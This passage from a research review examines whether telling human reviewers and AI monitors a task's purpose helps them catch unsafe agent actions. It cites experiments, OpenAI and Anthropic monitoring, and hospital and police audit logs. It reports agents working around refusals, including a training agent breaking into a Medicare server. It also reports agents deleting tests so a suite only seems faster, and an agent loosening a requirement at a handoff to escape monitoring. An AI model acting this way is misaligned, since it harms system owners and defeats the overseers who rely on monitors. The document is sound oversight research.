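| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The description and the action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| All of that, the user's original authorisation and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

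Adding the authorisation and the log cut unsafe approvals by about 11 percentage points and acceptable ones by only 2.5, which suggests that reviewers became better at telling the two apart, not merely stricter. However, only 20 reviewers saw each screen. A rough 95% interval for the 11-point drop runs from a 1-point rise to a 23-point drop, and that assumes every decision was independent, which wasn't the case. Reviewers also received the authorisation and the log together, so either could account for the improvement.

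The authorisation in this experiment included more than a purpose. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". A planted note leads the agent to build a file from the raw invoice rows, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The task calls for sending the auditor a file, so a reviewer who knew only that the work was for an audit would have every reason to approve. The reviewer needs the restriction to know that raw rows are not allowed, and the log to see that the file contains them.

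Hossain and colleagues also tested the automated monitor that supplies the facts on the last screen. When they removed its check against the user's policy, which again stated what was permitted but not why, it detected 38% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%, and its false alerts rose from 4% to 13%. For this monitor at least, the check reduced both missed violations and false alerts.

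No published experiment appears to have compared how people oversee the same agent with and without seeing the purpose of its task, with everything else held the same. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compares people doing web tasks themselves with people watching OpenAI's Operator agent do them, so it does not test the effect of showing the purpose.

### Reasons, explanations and confidence

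A reason can persuade people even if it contains no information. In an experiment that Ellen Langer and two colleagues published in 1978, someone asked 120 people at a photocopier for permission to go first. When the requester had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request with no reason, 94% agreed if the requester mentioned being in a rush, and 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explained nothing. With twenty pages, the empty reason made no difference (24% agreed with or without it), while mentioning the rush raised agreement to 42%.

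Most permission prompts are small requests, so an agent's note such as "needed to complete the task" might work the same way. But agreeing to a favour is different from checking for danger, and the people at the copier had no task purpose to compare the reason with.

Hossain and colleagues cite research on AI advice from 2021 and 2023 for the view that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI system unless the explanations make its output easier to check. An explanation can help a reviewer find an error quickly, but it can also lead the reviewer to assume that somebody has already checked the output.

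Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found both effects when they studied people checking the answers of Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent. In the last of their three studies, 12 people each judged eight answers. For half of the answers, they saw the usual record of the agent's steps. For the rest, they also saw a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, contradicted or unknown, and a list of the agent's assumptions. In a task about the price of museum passes, for example, the agent might assume that the family doesn't want to bring guests.

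People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the lists and 35 of 48 without them. The published figures imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers under each display, so their false-negative rate didn't change. But their average confidence in those wrong acceptances was higher with the lists, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. This is a large effect (0.85 standard deviations), though its 95% interval runs from almost nothing to 1.88. When people found an error, they took about 230 seconds with the lists and 271 without them, but this difference could be chance.

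The marks next to the requirements followed the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. Because the display combined the principal's requirements with the agent's claim to have satisfied them, the study does not show that seeing the requirements alone makes people less careful. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks added to the false confidence. The same list without ticks might have made people check for themselves.

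Their previous study compared three summaries of the agent's work, again with 12 people. When the answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so this difference is only suggestive. The reasons people gave are more revealing. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical, or that they would have done something similar. The sensible sequence of steps reassured them, even though one step had been carried out badly and made the result wrong.

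Knowing the goal can also draw attention away from how an agent reaches it. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said they knew what the end result should be and didn't care which commands the agent used to get there. They then had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed a defect that made a visible check fail, but when a defect passed the checks, they often missed it and remained confident. Similarly, an engineer who thinks only about daily releases could see a test suite finish in twelve minutes and never ask about the deleted tests, so no one would need to offer an excuse for them.

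### What code reviewers read besides the code

Human code reviewers are used to working with a stated purpose, since developers usually describe what a pull request is for. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects. Developers valued statements of purpose for preserving the reasons behind a change, but of all the parts of a description, a statement of the kind of feedback wanted best predicted acceptance. Developers who ask for particular feedback may also write better code, and acceptance doesn't show that the reviewer found the faults. The analysis therefore doesn't show whether a stated purpose makes reviewers more accurate.

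Information other than the code can change a reviewer's verdict. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an experiment in which people were more likely to reject a pull request attributed to a woman or an automated bug-fixing program than the same request attributed to a man. The author's description of a change could plausibly affect the verdict too, but few experiments seem to have shown people the same change with an honest description, a misleading one or none. It is unclear whether a false assurance would affect human reviewers as strongly as it affected the AI reviewers that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested.

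### What would make a purpose useful to a person

Knowing a task's purpose probably helps reviewers most if they read it before seeing the action or the agent's account of it. A reviewer who has already thought about what shortening a test suite should involve can notice when a command doesn't belong. If reviewers start with the command and a note explaining it, they are more likely to ask whether the note sounds reasonable, and it usually will. One person who checked Magentic-UI's answers used the first method, looking more closely whenever the agent took a different path from the one they would have taken. But none of these studies directly tests the effect of reading order.

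The stated purpose also has to rule out some actions. "So that engineers can release daily" rules out very little that would make the tests faster. Adding "with every current check still in place" takes a few seconds and rules out deleting checks, much as "summary totals only" works in the invoice case. The addition arguably turns the purpose into a partial statement of authorisation, but a reviewer who has half a minute to decide doesn't need to distinguish purpose from authorisation.

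Even a precise purpose is little use to a reviewer who can't tell what an action will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that a command's effect depends on the programs it calls and the files already present, neither of which appears in its text. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and tells an automated approver what changed. On a benchmark that hides harmful behaviour inside tools, 7.8% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. A human reviewer would presumably benefit from the same report, since "This command removes 40 tests, including all the tests of the login page" is much easier to compare with a purpose than the name of a clean-up script.

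The report has to come from a record of what the command did, since an agent's own description would bring back the problem of the green ticks. The last screen that Hossain and colleagues tested follows this rule. It shows the authorisation in the user's own words, then the combined effect of the pending action and the steps that led to it, with links to the recorded events. It doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the authorisation. Unsafe approvals were 8 points lower than with the plain log, but the 95% interval runs from a drop of about 20 points to a rise of about 4. For violations that involved a dependency across several steps, the new screen gave no advantage, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with each screen.

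None of this will help a reviewer who has stopped reading the prompts. People took about twice as long on the screens with the most information as on the shortest one, and few users would spend half a minute on each of fifty prompts. Hossain and colleagues suggest having software decide the clear cases and send people only those with incomplete evidence, noting what is missing. A person who sees three such requests in a day might read the task's purpose each time.

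## Evidence from deployed agents and incidents

Deployed monitors have to judge actions that nobody designed as a test. The companies that run these monitors have published some of their findings, along with accounts of several serious incidents. These reports show what kinds of bad action occur in practice, but they are a poor guide to how many go unnoticed.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

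In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for its staff's coding agents. It ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. The monitor read everything the agents saw and did, including their chains of thought, and flagged behaviour inconsistent with the user's intent or company policy. The more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic.

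A member of the monitoring team said that the main kind of misalignment they saw was an obsession with completing the task, or with seeming to complete it. OpenAI also reported that its models could be too eager to work around restrictions to achieve the user's goal, especially when the request inadvertently encouraged this. It had seen no evidence that the models had motives beyond the original task.

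A monitor that checked only for purpose would approve the actions of an agent that works around a restriction to finish its task. Those actions are overreach, but they serve the purpose, and they will fit it better the more single-mindedly the agent pursues the task.

An agent can seem to complete a task without doing so, for example by emptying the slow tests when asked to speed up a test suite. A monitor is more likely to detect this if it is given the engineers' reason for wanting a faster suite.

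OpenAI also described an agent that was asked for the time hundreds of times and eventually began replying with demands to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. Whatever the cause, almost any comparison with the task would catch it, because telling someone the time doesn't involve deleting anything.

OpenAI said in support of the monitor that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, and more. That standard is easy to meet, because employees report only what they happen to notice. They would probably notice a deleted folder but miss an agent reading a file it didn't need.

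Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: the agent is overeager, misjudges the effects, follows instructions planted by an attacker, or pursues a goal of its own. In March 2026, Anthropic said it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. It tuned auto mode's classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because its internal testing had produced examples of both.

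In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent sought a role with full control of the account. Anthropic says the classifier caught the mismatch between the request and the role. The role would have served the user's purpose, because it allowed reading the bills, but it exceeded the read-only limit on what the user had authorised.

### Asking the operator to compare

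OpenAI sells access to its models to companies that build their own agents, and it monitors some of those agents too. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly when the consequences could be serious, such as when it transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system checks the agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so an action may be over before the monitor finds a problem, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. Some types of request can trigger alerts but not an automatic stop, and the system doesn't cover requests through the Chat Completions interface.

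A flag means only that someone should review what the agent did. When the system stops a conversation, OpenAI tells the customer to show the error to the person responsible for the task and have them compare the agent's actions with the intended work. The alert names at most a category of concern and sometimes gives no reason, so the customer needs its own record of the agent's actions.

The customer also needs a record of the intended work. Someone who set a single task this morning will remember it, but a company's software may send out thousands of tasks from one template, and the employee who receives the alert may never have seen the template or know why someone wrote it. A purpose written down before the run would give that employee something to compare the actions with. Without it, they might infer the task from what the agent did, which makes it easy to conclude that nothing went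 wrong.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic tried to compare auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, and had a model grade each one on two scales from 0 to 10. The first scale measured how severe the harm was. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

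Among the flagged sessions in which people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

The second scale separates harm that the user ordered from harm that the agent chose, which few other reports do. However, it measures authorisation but not purpose. An agent that deleted production data to make room for the user's report would get the same grades as one that deleted it for its own reasons. A third scale, for whether the action served the task, would have shown what share of the unrequested harm was overreach and what share was diversion.

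The comparison between the two modes is weaker than it looks, mainly because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran a million sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, and auto mode would be slightly more dangerous. If the pipeline had instead flagged equal numbers from each mode, auto mode would be less than half as dangerous as manual mode. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group, so readers can't tell which scenario is closer to the truth, or how much of the gap could be chance.

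The two groups of users may also differ, since auto mode was still optional in May and June and people who turned it on may have been doing different work. Every session came from an account whose owner had agreed to let Anthropic use the data for training and analysis.

By June, about 48% of active command-line users had created rules that in practice let almost any command run without a prompt, so some of the harmful commands in the manual approval sessions may have run without anyone seeing them. The figures compare auto mode with manual approval as people actually use it, and a careful reviewer might do much better than 6.3%.

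The grader is another possible source of error. Auto mode's classifier makes most of its mistakes by treating a vague request as consent. If the grading model has the same weakness, it will have labeled some of the harm the classifier let through as requested by the user, and the 2.4% figure will be too low.

### A break-in during a research task

An incident in Australia in June 2026 is useful for testing the different checks because the task was harmless and the agent seems never to have abandoned it. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. According to the company's statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), such tasks train a model to find and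 analyse public information, and the models should answer them from published statistics.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and messages released through Australia's parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records.

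The government puts more weight on the site's refusals. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, said that the site's blocks were clearly telling the agent "no" and that the agent found a way around them. OpenAI concedes in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

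Three reviewers watching the run could have applied different tests. One would have asked whether each step could help with the task, and another whether anyone had authorised it. The third would have flagged any agent that was refused something and then tried another way to get it.

| The agent's step | Could it help with the task? | Had anyone authorised it? | Was it a new attempt after a refusal? |
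|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up published figures | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trying to get non-public data from the Institute | Yes | No | Yes, from the second attempt onward |
| Running commands on the Medicare server | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retrieving credentials and writing files | Possibly, as a way to reach more data | No | Only as part of the same break-in |

The reviewer who asked only whether a step could help would probably have approved nearly all of this. A Medicare statistics portal is an obvious place to look for data on drug spending, and breaking into it was one way to get that data.

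A reviewer could apply the purpose more strictly by asking how often an honest agent with this task would do such a thing. Very few questions about skin medicines lead to running commands on a government server, so the break-in would stand out. The reviewer might well infer that the agent had been diverted to another purpose. That inference appears to be wrong, but the break-in would still have been worth flagging.

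A lot also depends on which purpose the reviewer reads. An agent can get the requested figure by breaking in, but that does not serve OpenAI's purpose in setting the question, which was to train a model to work with public information. A reviewer who read "find the spending per person, to practise answering from published statistics" would have had grounds to object as soon as the agent went after non-public data at the Institute. The added phrase serves the same function as "summary totals only" in the invoice experiment.

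The authorisation check gives the clearest answer about the break-in. Nobody at OpenAI had permitted it, or could have, because the server belonged to the Australian government. But when an agent uses other people's systems, a reviewer has to know what the owners allow, and OpenAI found cases in its review where this was far from obvious. Its agents came across an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve aggregate survey results and settings. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that the agents should have been able to see, because the answer depends on the agency's policies. In New South Wales, a public crime-mapping tool supplies credentials to anyone's browser, and a model that made requests through it received internal logs and settings. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles initially said that the agents' dealings with these other sites appeared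 to be "entirely normal".

Chetan Arora, who teaches software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, favours the rule about refusals. He told The Indian Express that the system should have treated another attempt after a denial as a red flag. Based on the published timeline, this rule might have raised an alarm while the agent was still trying to access the Institute's data, before it reached the Medicare server. The rule also doesn't require the reviewer to decide what the task was for, so the task's purpose can't be used to excuse the repeated attempt.

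Agents run into refusals constantly, such as when a password has expired or a website blocks automated visitors. A researcher who can't get a table from one agency will reasonably look for it at another, and the agent's first visit to the Medicare portal was apparently a routine search for statistics. If every attempt after a refusal counted as a violation, reviewers would soon tire of the flags, as they do of permission prompts. The rule has to pick out attempts to get what the refusal was protecting, and to apply it, the reviewer needs some idea of the agent's task. An agent asked to find published statistics can be expected to try another published table, but not to try to access the restricted data behind it.

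In Anthropic's auto mode, when the classifier blocks an action, the agent is instructed to find a safer path and not to work around the block. Incidents in Anthropic's log illustrate why agents might need this instruction. In one, an agent hit a login error and began searching through settings files for other access keys. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

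Auto mode also returns control to the user after repeated denials, but it counts only denials by its own classifier. The classifier doesn't read tool results, where a website's refusal would appear, so it could have evaluated the commands sent to the Medicare server without any record of the site's refusal. The reviewer for OpenAI's Codex does read tool results, so it could in principle also count refusals from outside systems.

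Any checks OpenAI had in June did not stop the run. The 99.9% coverage it announced in March was for coding work, and the run happened during training and evaluation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in ways they were not meant to. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his claim that this allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to a further hack within 48 hours. OpenAI took about 12 weeks to notify the agency that runs Medicare.

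Such an alarm still requires someone to specify what the models are meant to do online. Arora complains more generally that companies deploy agents without specifying this, so their monitors check against "a vague, unwritten sense of 'good behaviour'".

### Checking the purpose at a handoff

Even a well-written purpose can get lost when an agent passes part of its task to a subagent, because the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message.

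Auto mode deals with this by running its classifier at both ends of the handoff. At the start, the record still shows that an agent wrote the instruction, and the classifier can block it. At the end, the classifier reads everything the subagent did, because a planted instruction could have hijacked a subagent that started with a legitimate job. If it finds a problem then, it attaches a warning to the results and passes them on. The subagent's individual actions also go through the normal checks while it works.

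The classifier's check at the start works best when the first agent has added something to the engineer's request. If the agent tells the subagent to upload a settings file, the classifier can check the request and find no mention of an upload. Omissions are harder to notice. Suppose the engineer asks for a faster test suite "so that engineers can release daily, with every current check still in place", and the agent tells a subagent to "get the running time under fifteen minutes". The instruction fairly describes part of the job and contains nothing unauthorised. But if the subagent then deletes forty tests, a monitor that sees only the subagent's session has no purpose or restriction to compare the deletions with.

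Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. An agent loosened a requirement during a handoff, and the looser wording was then taken as permission to drop the requirement. A reviewer at the handoff therefore needs to check the instruction for omissions as well as additions.

Developers could also copy the principal's words into every subagent's session, labelled as the principal's, and tell the monitor to compare actions with those words as well as with the subagent's instruction. This would protect against both additions and omissions. It would also give the monitor more to read, which Anthropic suspects can impair its judgement, and some subagents might try to do the whole task. Both problems seem manageable if the principal has stated the purpose and its limits in a sentence or two, but they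 would be worse if the limits were scattered across an hour of conversation.

An agent can drift in a similar way during a long session without any handoff. Arora describes agents that gain access to more tools and systems over time, while nobody reconsiders whether that access still suits the original task. No single step looks like an incident. A purpose written at the start at least gives a reviewer a fixed standard to compare with each new permission request.

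### Missed cases and missing comparisons

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI searched older training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour and found the Medicare break-in. The Australian government had not noticed it, and Albanese said that the investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

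The number of known incidents therefore depends on how hard companies search and what they search for. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity and is reviewing 50 petabytes of data, reportedly costing over $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the review goes back to November 2025, so it won't find earlier incidents. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable breach of Australian government sites.

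Searches of this kind are better at finding break-ins than misuse of legitimate access. An agent that runs commands on somebody else's server leaves an obvious trace, but when an agent on a documentation task opens a credentials file it has permission to read, the record looks like thousands of others. According to Arora, current monitoring is likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never trigger an alarm, and the use of authorised tools for unintended purposes. Overreach may dominate the published reports partly because it is easier to see than diversion, so the reports are weak evidence that diversions are rare.

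According to The Indian Express, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that an action can be missed because it falls outside the monitor's criteria, it never reaches the monitor, the monitor fails to detect it, or a human reviewer wrongly clears it. Telling the reviewer the task's purpose might help with some of these problems, but it can't help with actions the monitor never sees.

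Early accounts of an incident can also be wrong. OpenAI's first email to the Australian authorities said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. That detail matters a good deal to a reviewer deciding whether the agent was still only looking for spending figures.

Checks look better in hindsight than they would have at the time. A rule about refusals would have flagged the Medicare run, but it is much harder to tell how many harmless runs it would also have flagged. OpenAI says its review covered billions of runs. If the rule wrongly flagged only one run in 100,000, it would produce 10,000 false alarms per billion runs.

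The most important limitation of incidents as evidence is that they have no comparison group. Nobody ran the Medicare task both with a monitor that knew its purpose and with one that didn't. The incident therefore doesn't show whether a well-stated purpose would have helped a monitor detect the break-in, or whether a loosely stated one would have led it to excuse the break-in.

Companies could get part of the comparison from records they already have. OpenAI could apply the same monitor to the Medicare run three times, giving it first the question alone, then adding the restriction to published statistics, and then adding the reason for the training. Doing the same with a large sample of ordinary research runs would show how each addition changes the false-positive rate. One incident would be far too few to measure the false-negative rate, but a review that has led to more than 100 notifications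 has presumably found others.

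## Stated reasons as an audit standard in hospitals and police databases

Hospitals and police forces asked staff to account for opening sensitive records long before AI agents existed. Their logs are only indirect evidence about agents because they cover employees. Researchers who study the logs also seldom know which accesses were improper, so they can't calculate a false-negative rate. But the logs do show how well two reference standards work in daily use. One is the reason given by the person opening the record, and the other is the reason an auditor infers from records kept for other purposes.

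In the European Union, the rule behind such practice is Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later uses incompatible with them. The organisation must settle the purpose by the time it collects the data. The article doesn't require a hospital to make each doctor type a reason for each record, though that is one way to enforce it. The GDPR doesn't govern police database searches in the United States, where many forces require a reason anyway.

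### Working out the reason from other records

*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) notes that American law requires hospitals to log who opened a patient's record, what they did and when. Such a log doesn't include the reason for opening the record. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) proposed inferring the reason from the rest of the hospital's database. They thought that typing a reason every time would burden staff too much. Strict access rules also seemed impractical to them, because medical students and junior doctors change departments as often as once a week, and wrongly denying access to a record can harm a patient.

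Their method looks for a chain of entries that connects the patient to the person who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment links them and explains why he opened her record. A longer chain could explain why Dr Dave opened Bob's record if Bob had an appointment with Dr Mike, who works in the same department as Dr Dave. Software finds the common patterns, and an administrator reviews them before use. Fabbri and Lefevre (2013), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, later added patients' diagnoses as a source of explanations. The system filters out the accesses it can explain, so a compliance officer has fewer to check by hand.

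The 2011 study used a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, covering about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 staff to the records of 124,000 patients.

| Accesses examined | Links that counted as an explanation | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All | An appointment, visit or document connecting the patient with that employee, or an earlier access by the same employee | 90% |
| Each employee's first access to a patient's record | An appointment, visit or document connecting the two | 11% |
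| All, on the seventh day | The links used for the 90% figure, plus the same links to a member of the employee's inferred team | Over 94% |

Much of the 94% comes from repeat accesses, which make up most of the log. If a nurse opens a neighbour's record without good reason, that access counts as an explanation for her next one, although the first should still stand out.

An employee's first access to a patient's record is harder to explain because patients book appointments with a doctor and not with the nurses who assist. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore inferred teams by grouping employees who had opened the same records during the first six days, then tested these teams on the seventh day. One inferred team clearly matched the hospital's cancer centre.

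A method that explains every access is useless, so the researchers also mixed in an equal number of fake accesses, which paired random employees with random patients. With the inferred teams, fewer than one in ten of the explained accesses were fake. When the researchers added laboratory, medication and radiology records, the share rose to about a third, because more records create more connections between patients and employees, some of them coincidental. A monitor that searches hard enough for a connection between an AI agent's command and its task can also find a coincidental one.

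Random pairs are also an easy test, because a random employee and a random patient usually have no connection. Someone who snoops on a famous patient in their own department does have one, so the inferred teams could explain the access. The test is therefore a poor measure of how much real misuse the method would miss. Hospitals' usual audit rules, such as flagging anyone who opens a relative's record, are not much better understood. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (Hedda, Malin and colleagues, 2018) found little scientific study of whether these rules detect inappropriate access.

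False alarms are also a problem. If the method left 6% of a week's accesses unexplained, reviewers would have about 270,000 to check. Many of the unexplained accesses came from anaesthetists and nurses who help other departments with intravenous lines. Their work is legitimate, but the data didn't record why each nurse had treated a patient. An auditor who relies on other records can't easily tell whether an access had no valid reason or the reason just wasn't recorded.

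### Reasons that hospital staff enter

Other hospitals do ask for a reason, at least when an access falls outside the usual rules. Alassia, Benítez and colleagues (2015), in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, studied 20.5 million accesses at a hospital in Buenos Aires. The hospital's rules covered 85% of these automatically, for example when a family doctor had seen the patient in the past 180 days. For the rest, staff had to choose a reason from a pop-up window, and one option let them write their own. Of the reasons staff wrote themselves, 52% were nonsense or unclear abbreviations.

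Over the year, staff used the free-text option much less. Alassia and colleagues suggest that people had learned to choose "patient under my care", which opened the record in two clicks. The log may have looked better because a clear category replaced the gibberish, but nobody checked whether the patients were in those employees' care.

The informative reasons were still useful. Many came from staff who handled nutrition, referrals or billing, whose work the original rules hadn't covered, so the hospital could add rules for these groups. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, similarly found that uninformative or ready-made reasons, together with the size of the log, made it infeasible to audit for misuse at another hospital, but that the informative reasons showed how to reduce the need for exceptional access. An agent's justifications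 might likewise help developers find acceptable actions that a monitor wrongly blocks, even if they are poor evidence that a particular action was acceptable.

A "break-the-glass" system lets staff override a restriction in an emergency if they give a reason. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) examines one at a hospital in Porto. Portuguese law limits who may see genetic reports, so the system warned anyone else who tried to open one about the law and the possible consequences before letting them proceed.

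Between May 2009 and December 2012, staff outside the authorised group tried to open genetic reports 5,608 times. They gave up at the warning in 45% of cases and gave a reason and continued in the other 55%.

| Reason for going ahead | Accesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Urgency", chosen from the menu | 1,229 | 40% |
| The user belongs, or should belong, to the authorised group, also from the menu | 834 | 27% |
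| A reason in the user's own words | 1,008 | 33% |

The heaviest users tended to repeat one reason. One chose "urgency" for 134 of 137 accesses, and another claimed to belong to the authorised group all 131 times. A third typed "I asked the patient's exam" 124 times. That reason may well have been true each time, and a hospital could confirm it from the record of who ordered the test. "Urgency" is much harder to check because it doesn't refer to any particular event.

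Staff also enter poor reasons when they override prescription warnings. At two Saudi hospitals, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, 68% of the typed reasons were strings such as "CCCC". However, staff typed a reason for fewer than one override in 200. They usually chose one from a menu or gave none.

### Police searches of licence-plate cameras

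Flock Safety sells American police forces cameras that photograph passing vehicles and record where and when each appeared. Officers can search the network for a particular plate. Until late 2025, they had to type a reason first, but the system accepted almost any text as a reason.

IBTimes Australia's *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'* reports on an analysis of these entries by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. An officer in Indiana searched more than 19,000 cameras and entered "LMAO" as the reason. More than 30 agencies entered "TBD", for a total of over 6,300 searches. Such entries are probably rare, since 6,300 would be about one in 2,000 of the more than 12 million searches EFF used in its earlier investigations.

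Generic words are a bigger problem than jokes. Wisconsin Examiner found nearly 20,000 searches by agencies across Wisconsin for which the only reason was "investigation". The Waukesha County sheriff's department entered that word for more than 6,700 searches, according to Ban the Cams' *Waukesha Sheriff Flock system data raises questions* (2025). The department also entered "f", "hunt" and "nathan". When the Examiner asked what these meant, a lieutenant replied that they related to investigations, some still active, and declined to explain further. All of these searches may have been proper, but the log would look the same if they weren't.

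The reason field exposed some questionable uses. EFF found that a sheriff's office in Missouri had run six searches across 2,853 networks with "employment" as the reason, and that several agencies had entered "residency verification". The Waukesha department used the cameras for evictions. According to the ACLU of Oregon, reporters who went through local logs found thousands of searches that mentioned "ICE" (the federal immigration agency), "immigration" or "deportee", and one about an abortion. In these cases, officers presumably wrote the truth because they thought the search was allowed, or at least that nobody would object.

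Officers who know that a search is forbidden have an incentive to enter a false reason for it. FOX 13 News' *Flock adds new guardrails* describes a Florida officer accused of searching for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026. He allegedly entered reasons including "Drugs/Narcotics", although she was not under criminal investigation. He reportedly told investigators that he wanted to know where his children were. More than 50 officers have faced accusations or charges of misusing Flock cameras, and most of the documented cases involve current or former partners or people connected with them.

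A reviewer reading any one of those 700 searches would have seen an ordinary police purpose. The repetition and the absence of a case involving the car were suspicious. *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*, from Have I Been Flocked, a site critical of Flock, makes a similar point about 400 searches for one plate under the reason "sus". The searches warrant an investigation, though they prove nothing by themselves.

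Exposing bad reasons can also lead people to write better-sounding ones. After EFF found a slur for Romani people in the search logs of police in Sacramento, the department said it had reminded staff "to be mindful about how they document investigative reasons". Staff could follow that advice and still run the same searches. Similarly, when OpenAI penalised agents for writing about cheating, the remaining cheating became harder to find.

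In December 2025 Flock announced a compulsory menu of offence types and made the typed reason optional. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* objects that officers can pick an acceptable purpose from the menu whether or not it is accurate. Flock also told customers that the audit logs it shares between agencies would no longer include officers' names, the plates they searched or their typed reasons, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*. The company said this would protect active investigations and officers' safety. But without names and plates, an outside reader can't tell whether one officer has searched for the same car hundreds of times.

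Flock's newer rules rely less on officers' stated reasons. By the end of 2026, officers will have to enter a case code except in emergencies, and the system will flag emergency searches for review. Flock also now requires police customers to use a tool that looks for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one plate. ConsumerAffairs' *Police have abused Flock cameras* adds clusters of late-night searches to these patterns. The system locks out flagged users until an administrator has reviewed their activity.

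### Who wrote the evidence

These systems differ in how much control the person under review has over what the reviewer reads.

| Evidence for the purpose | Who produces it | Closest counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| A typed reason, such as "investigation" | The searcher | The agent's justification |
| A category from a menu | The institution writes the options and the searcher picks one | A justification in approved wording |
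| A case code | Usually someone else opens the case, but the searcher decides which one to cite | A justification that points to a record the monitor can check |
| An appointment or test order | Usually staff arranging the patient's care | Independent evidence of what the task requires |

A typed reason resembles an agent's justification because the person under review writes it. The appointment is closer to a principal's stated purpose because it normally exists before the access. However, an auditor has to infer the purpose from the appointment and may get it wrong.

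The value of a case code as an audit standard depends on how it is checked. If the software only checks that the code exists, an officer can cite any open case. The officer's choice matters much less if a reviewer checks whether the plate belongs to someone in that case. Such a check would probably have exposed the searches in the Florida case, because the wife was not under investigation.

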